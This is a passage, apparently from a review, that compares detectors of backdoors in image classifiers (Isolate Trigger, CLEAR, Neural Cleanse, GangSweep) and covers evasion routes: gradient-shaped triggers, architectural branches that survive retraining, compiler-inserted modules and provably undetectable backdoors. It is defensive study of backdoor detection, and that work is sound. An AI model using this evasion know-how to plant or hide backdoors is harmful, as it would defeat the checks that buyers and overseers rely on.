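CASSOCK is a type of attack that works only on inputs from chosen source classes. GangSweep identified 56% of the classes infected by CASSOCK, although its persistence test should in principle handle this restriction. Neural Cleanse identified 95%, which is unexpected under the averaging argument. The trigger may have worked on more source classes than the attacker intended, or the search may have found a different pattern.

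The baselines may be capable of better results. MESA identified only 38% of infected classes on MNIST with a plain patch, the kind of backdoor Qiao and colleagues designed it for. A wrong setting for the trigger size could explain the low result.

Sun and colleagues also report accuracy, but it is misleading here. On GTSRB, Neural Cleanse was 95% accurate against the stripes while finding only 10% of the infected classes. If one of the 43 classes is the target, a detector that labels every class clean is 97.7% accurate.

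The usual reply to a trigger that works on only one source class is to search each pair of source and target classes separately. For N classes, this takes N(N − 1) searches:

| Classes | One search per target | One search per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| 2,622 | 2,622 | 6,872,262 |

Neural Cleanse took 5.2 hours on the face recogniser with 1,283 people. Searching all 1,644,806 pairs at the same speed would take about 278 days. A search for one pair could be faster because it uses fewer images, but the defender would also need enough images of every person. More searches would also produce more false alarms. If one search in a thousand wrongly reported a trigger, a clean model with 1,000 classes would produce about 999 false alarms.

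### Isolate Trigger

Isolate Trigger avoids the search over pairs by not choosing a target. In its first stage, called Steps, the defender trains a generative network on an image and its correct label, so that the output makes the image look more like its own class. The defender then subtracts the output from the image, which pushes the image away from its class.

Sun and colleagues expect a backdoor to make the label change sooner and to pull many images towards the target class. For each source class, the program counts the labels given to the altered images and uses clustering to pick out the frequent ones as suspected target classes. This takes about 0.5 seconds per image on PubFig, compared with 57 for GangSweep, 250 for Neural Cleanse and 3,321 for MESA.

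The patterns from this first stage still contain features of the source class, such as parts of a face. A second stage therefore restricts the search to the pixels where the suspect model f reacts more strongly than a clean model f_s does. If x_i is a copy of the image x with a change at position i, the difference is

E_i = ‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖₂ − ‖f_s(x) − f_s(x_i)‖₂

For example, if a change moves the suspect model's output by 0.9 and the clean model's by 0.2, E_i is 0.7. The program keeps values between two thresholds and sets the rest close to zero. Sun and colleagues argue that the attacker's trigger lies in this middle range because the model learned it in fewer training passes than the real features but more thoroughly than noise.

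The second stage takes 541 seconds per image on PubFig, more than twice as long as Neural Cleanse, although the defender runs it only on suspicious classes. It also requires a clean model for comparison, which Sun and colleagues train on the defender's own clean data. However, a defender with enough data to train a good model has less reason to use someone else's model.

Sun and colleagues also tested Isolate Trigger, but not the other detectors, on models with several backdoors. With four backdoors in one MNIST model, it identified 86% of the infected classes. With backdoors triggered by squares, checkerboards, stripes and smiles in one PubFig model, it identified 89%.

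Sun and colleagues also applied Isolate Trigger to untampered models and recovered patterns that made the models predict one particular class 81% of the time on MNIST, 74% on GTSRB and 90% on PubFig. They call these patterns natural backdoors and recommend repairing them. Retraining reduced the success rates to below 0.3%. But the patterns are false alarms for someone who wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model.

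Against stripe triggers on GTSRB, the detector was 97% accurate and found 83% of the infected classes. If each model had one infected class out of 43, these figures imply that the detector also flagged about one clean class per model.

Sun and colleagues conclude that attackers may be unable to get around Isolate Trigger, because every attack needs a trigger. But they tested attacks that other people had designed before the method existed. An attacker who knows the method could try to evade either of its stages. It is also doubtful that every backdoor has a trigger.

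### A backdoor for a single image

Some backdoors affect only one image or a few pictures of the same object. For example, the attacker trains the model to mislabel one photograph of a car as a cat. These backdoors have no pattern that could be added to other images, so searching for such a pattern cannot reveal them.

In *CLEAR*, a 2021 conference paper, Zhu, Ning and colleagues tested detectors on models with such backdoors. They used four attacks on CIFAR-10, car photographs and a small ImageNet subset. Neural Cleanse, GangSweep, ABS and STRIP, which tests individual inputs, detected none of the tampered models. The patterns that Neural Cleanse and GangSweep recovered looked like the universal perturbations found in clean models. This result deserves more weight than an ordinary baseline comparison because the same five people had invented GangSweep a year earlier and had no reason to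 make it look bad.

Their new method, CLEAR, looks for a change that the mislabelled image causes inside the model. The image's internal features still resemble those of its real class, so learning the wrong label bends the decision boundary around them. This creates a small region assigned to the target class among features of the source class.

To find a pocket, CLEAR starts with the features of k clean images from a source class s. These are the anchors p_1 to p_k, and c is their average. For a possible target class t, gradient descent moves the anchors to minimise

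(1/k) Σ_i loss(s, f(p_i)) + loss(t, f(c)) + (α/k) Σ_i ‖p_i − c‖²

where f is the part of the model that turns features into a prediction. The first term keeps the anchors in class s and the second moves their average into class t. The third, weighted by α, keeps the anchors close together. Zhu and colleagues use five anchors and repeat the search from different starting points. They flag the model if more than half of the searches find a pocket.

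The choice of layer matters because, if only a linear layer follows the features, the average of several points in class s is also in class s, and no pocket can exist. For networks that end in a single linear layer, CLEAR takes the features from before the last block of convolutional layers. For other networks, the paper specifies the penultimate layer. If that meant the input to the final linear layer, the search would be impossible, so the program presumably used an earlier layer.

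The table shows the share of tampered models that CLEAR detected. The attack changed only the last layer of a trained model in the first column and the whole network in the second.

| Attack and dataset | Last layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Label Flipping, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Feature Collision, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 90.0% |
| Convex Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% | 95.7% |
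| Bullseye Polytope, several views of one car | 93.8% | 87.1% |
| Label Flipping, ImageNet subset | 95% | 60% |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet subset | 95% | 80% |

Zhu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for clean models. That is a serious omission, because clean networks also have adversarial perturbations close to most images, and some of those could look like pockets. The researchers suggest that a false alarm does little damage because the repair hardly affects accuracy. That argument is reasonable for someone who plans to repair the model anyway, but less so for someone deciding whether to accuse a supplier.

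The pockets helped repair backdoored models. When the backdoor covered several views of one car and the attack changed only the last layer, retraining on clean images left 90.0% of the models backdoored. Adding the pocket features with their correct labels reduced this to 8.8%.

CLEAR also searches every pair of classes. A search from one starting point takes less than a second, so ten searches per pair would take up to 15 minutes for a model with ten classes and up to 116 days for one with 1,000. Zhu and colleagues argue that attackers can't avoid creating a pocket without making the model visibly inaccurate, but they did not test this with an adaptive attack.

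### Small in one measure and large in another

Neural Cleanse and DeepInspect also assume that the target class needs an unusually small trigger. The stripes in Sun and colleagues' tests violate this assumption, which probably explains why Neural Cleanse did much worse on them than GangSweep did. FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF are better suited to such triggers.

Whether a trigger counts as small also depends on how it is measured. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, October 2026) compared ten attacks on four datasets and three network designs. The table shows two of its measures for CIFAR-100, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

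| Trigger | Sum of all changes | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 13.3 | 0.839 |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 24.3 | 0.020 |
| Warp (WaNet) | 55.3 | 0.177 |
| Blended picture | 232 | 0.191 |

The patch has the smallest total change but the largest change at any single pixel. Penalties that add up the changes, like DeepInspect's, therefore suit patches. The colour reduction has a larger total, although it is nearly invisible at every pixel.

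Tajalli and colleagues looked beyond the image for traces of the backdoor, which they call footprints, in the model's internal features and weights. Their summary by attack type shows that a small footprint in one place usually comes with a larger one elsewhere.

| Type of attack | Image | Features | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or blended picture | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Nearly invisible change | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
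| Designed to hide in the features | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Correct labels on the poisoned images | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Attacker controls training or edits the model | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

No type of attack had a small footprint in all three places. This supports using several kinds of test on the same model, since one may expose an attacker who evades another. Evading Neural Cleanse is therefore weak evidence that a backdoor would also evade FeatureRE or a test of the weights.

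However, most of these footprints can be measured only with triggered images, which a defender doesn't have. The image measures, for example, compare a clean picture with its triggered version. One exception is a measure of how strongly a single channel of the network can influence later layers, which requires only the weights. On CIFAR-10, this measure was 3.60 for Grond, an attack designed to leave few traces in the weights, and 6.09 for a clean model. A test that looked for unusually high values would have ranked the backdoored model as safer than the clean one.

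A small footprint can also mean that the attack failed. One attack designed to hide in the features succeeded only 30.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned. Its triggered images stayed close to clean ones partly because the model had barely learned the backdoor, so Tajalli and colleagues advise reading every footprint together with the success rate.

### Triggers that gradients can't reach

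DeepInspect and the other generator methods follow gradients through the suspect model. This works if an imperfect version of the trigger has some effect, because the generator can then improve it step by step. Planted backdoors often respond to imperfect triggers, as the wide range of working triggers in Qiao and colleagues' experiments shows.

An attacker doesn't have to leave such a convenient path. Pang and colleagues adapted an attack for four defences, and it did much better than the standard attack against all of them. *Gradient Shaping* presents strengthened backdoors that evaded Neural Cleanse, TABOR and K-arm. DeepInspect was not among the four defences, so these experiments don't show how it would fare.

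Gradients may also fail when the backdoor isn't in the trained weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys attacks that add a branch to the network's structure. The branch stays inactive on ordinary inputs and overrides the prediction when the trigger appears. If the branch responds only to the exact pattern, a nearly correct trigger has no more effect than a random one, so neither gradients nor query-based searches such as DeBackdoor's can refine a guess step by step.

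Childress and colleagues write that trigger inversion rarely deals with structural backdoors. The ESB attack in TrojanZoo, for example, adds a separate module and leaves the original network unchanged. Its target class had an anomaly index of 0.04 with Neural Cleanse and 0.01 with DeepInspect.

Other defences worked well against ESB. Averaging predictions over slightly noisy copies of each image reduced its success rate by 89 percentage points, while none of the other seven attacks lost more than half a point. At least in this early attack, the module recognises only the exact trigger, which hides it from a gradient search but also makes it fail when the pixels change slightly.

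Retraining is less likely to help. Childress and colleagues describe one experiment in which the weights were reset and the network was retrained on clean ImageNet data. The structural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with less than 2% for BadNets. A buyer who specified the architecture can compare it with the delivered model, which may reveal an obvious extra branch. But only 37% of professional reviewers in a user study noticed an added part, and a compromised compiler can insert one after the buyer has checked the source code.

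### What theory rules out

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors can't be found by any practical detector, meaning one whose running time stays manageable as the problem gets larger.

Their first result applies to any classifier, assuming secure digital signatures exist. A supplier can produce a backdoored version that a user with query-only access can't tell from the original. Finding even one input on which the two models differ would be computationally infeasible. The result does not cover a defender who can inspect the weights.

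The second result covers that defender, but only for some simple models with randomly chosen internal features. If certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored model of this kind from a clean one, even with the weights and the training data. Childress and colleagues cite this work as a reason to doubt that full access to a model always makes reliable detection possible. The proof doesn't extend to the deep convolutional networks in the experiments above, but it rules out a guarantee of detection for every type of model.

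Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when a defence is possible, using a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker changes a function's output on one input, the trigger, while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. The defender receives the function and an input and must decide whether that input is the trigger. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, so the attacker can't pick an input where the change would be especially hard to notice.

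With unlimited computing power, the outcome depends mainly on the VC dimension of the class of functions. This measure of flexibility is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The higher it is, the rarer the attacker's changes must be for a defence to work. With limited computing power, the defender can succeed for any class that is efficiently learnable from examples. Defence is easier than learning for small decision trees, but it is infeasible for general circuits of moderate size under cryptographic assumptions about how well a program can conceal its workings.

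The defender in this game judges one input as it arrives, as TRIM does, whereas a buyer using DeepInspect or one of its successors has to judge the model before anyone has used the trigger.

Neither the impossibility theorems nor the positive ones predict how often a detector will find a BadNets patch or a colour filter. The impossibility theorems concern attackers who build backdoors with cryptographic tools, and one such attacker is enough to rule out a universal guarantee. Ordinary attackers poison some images and train as usual, which leaves traces that detectors often find. The positive theorems show that a defence exists for some classes of functions, but not that a trained generator implements it. Measuring a detector's miss and false-alarm rates on ordinary attacks requires testing it on many tampered and clean models.
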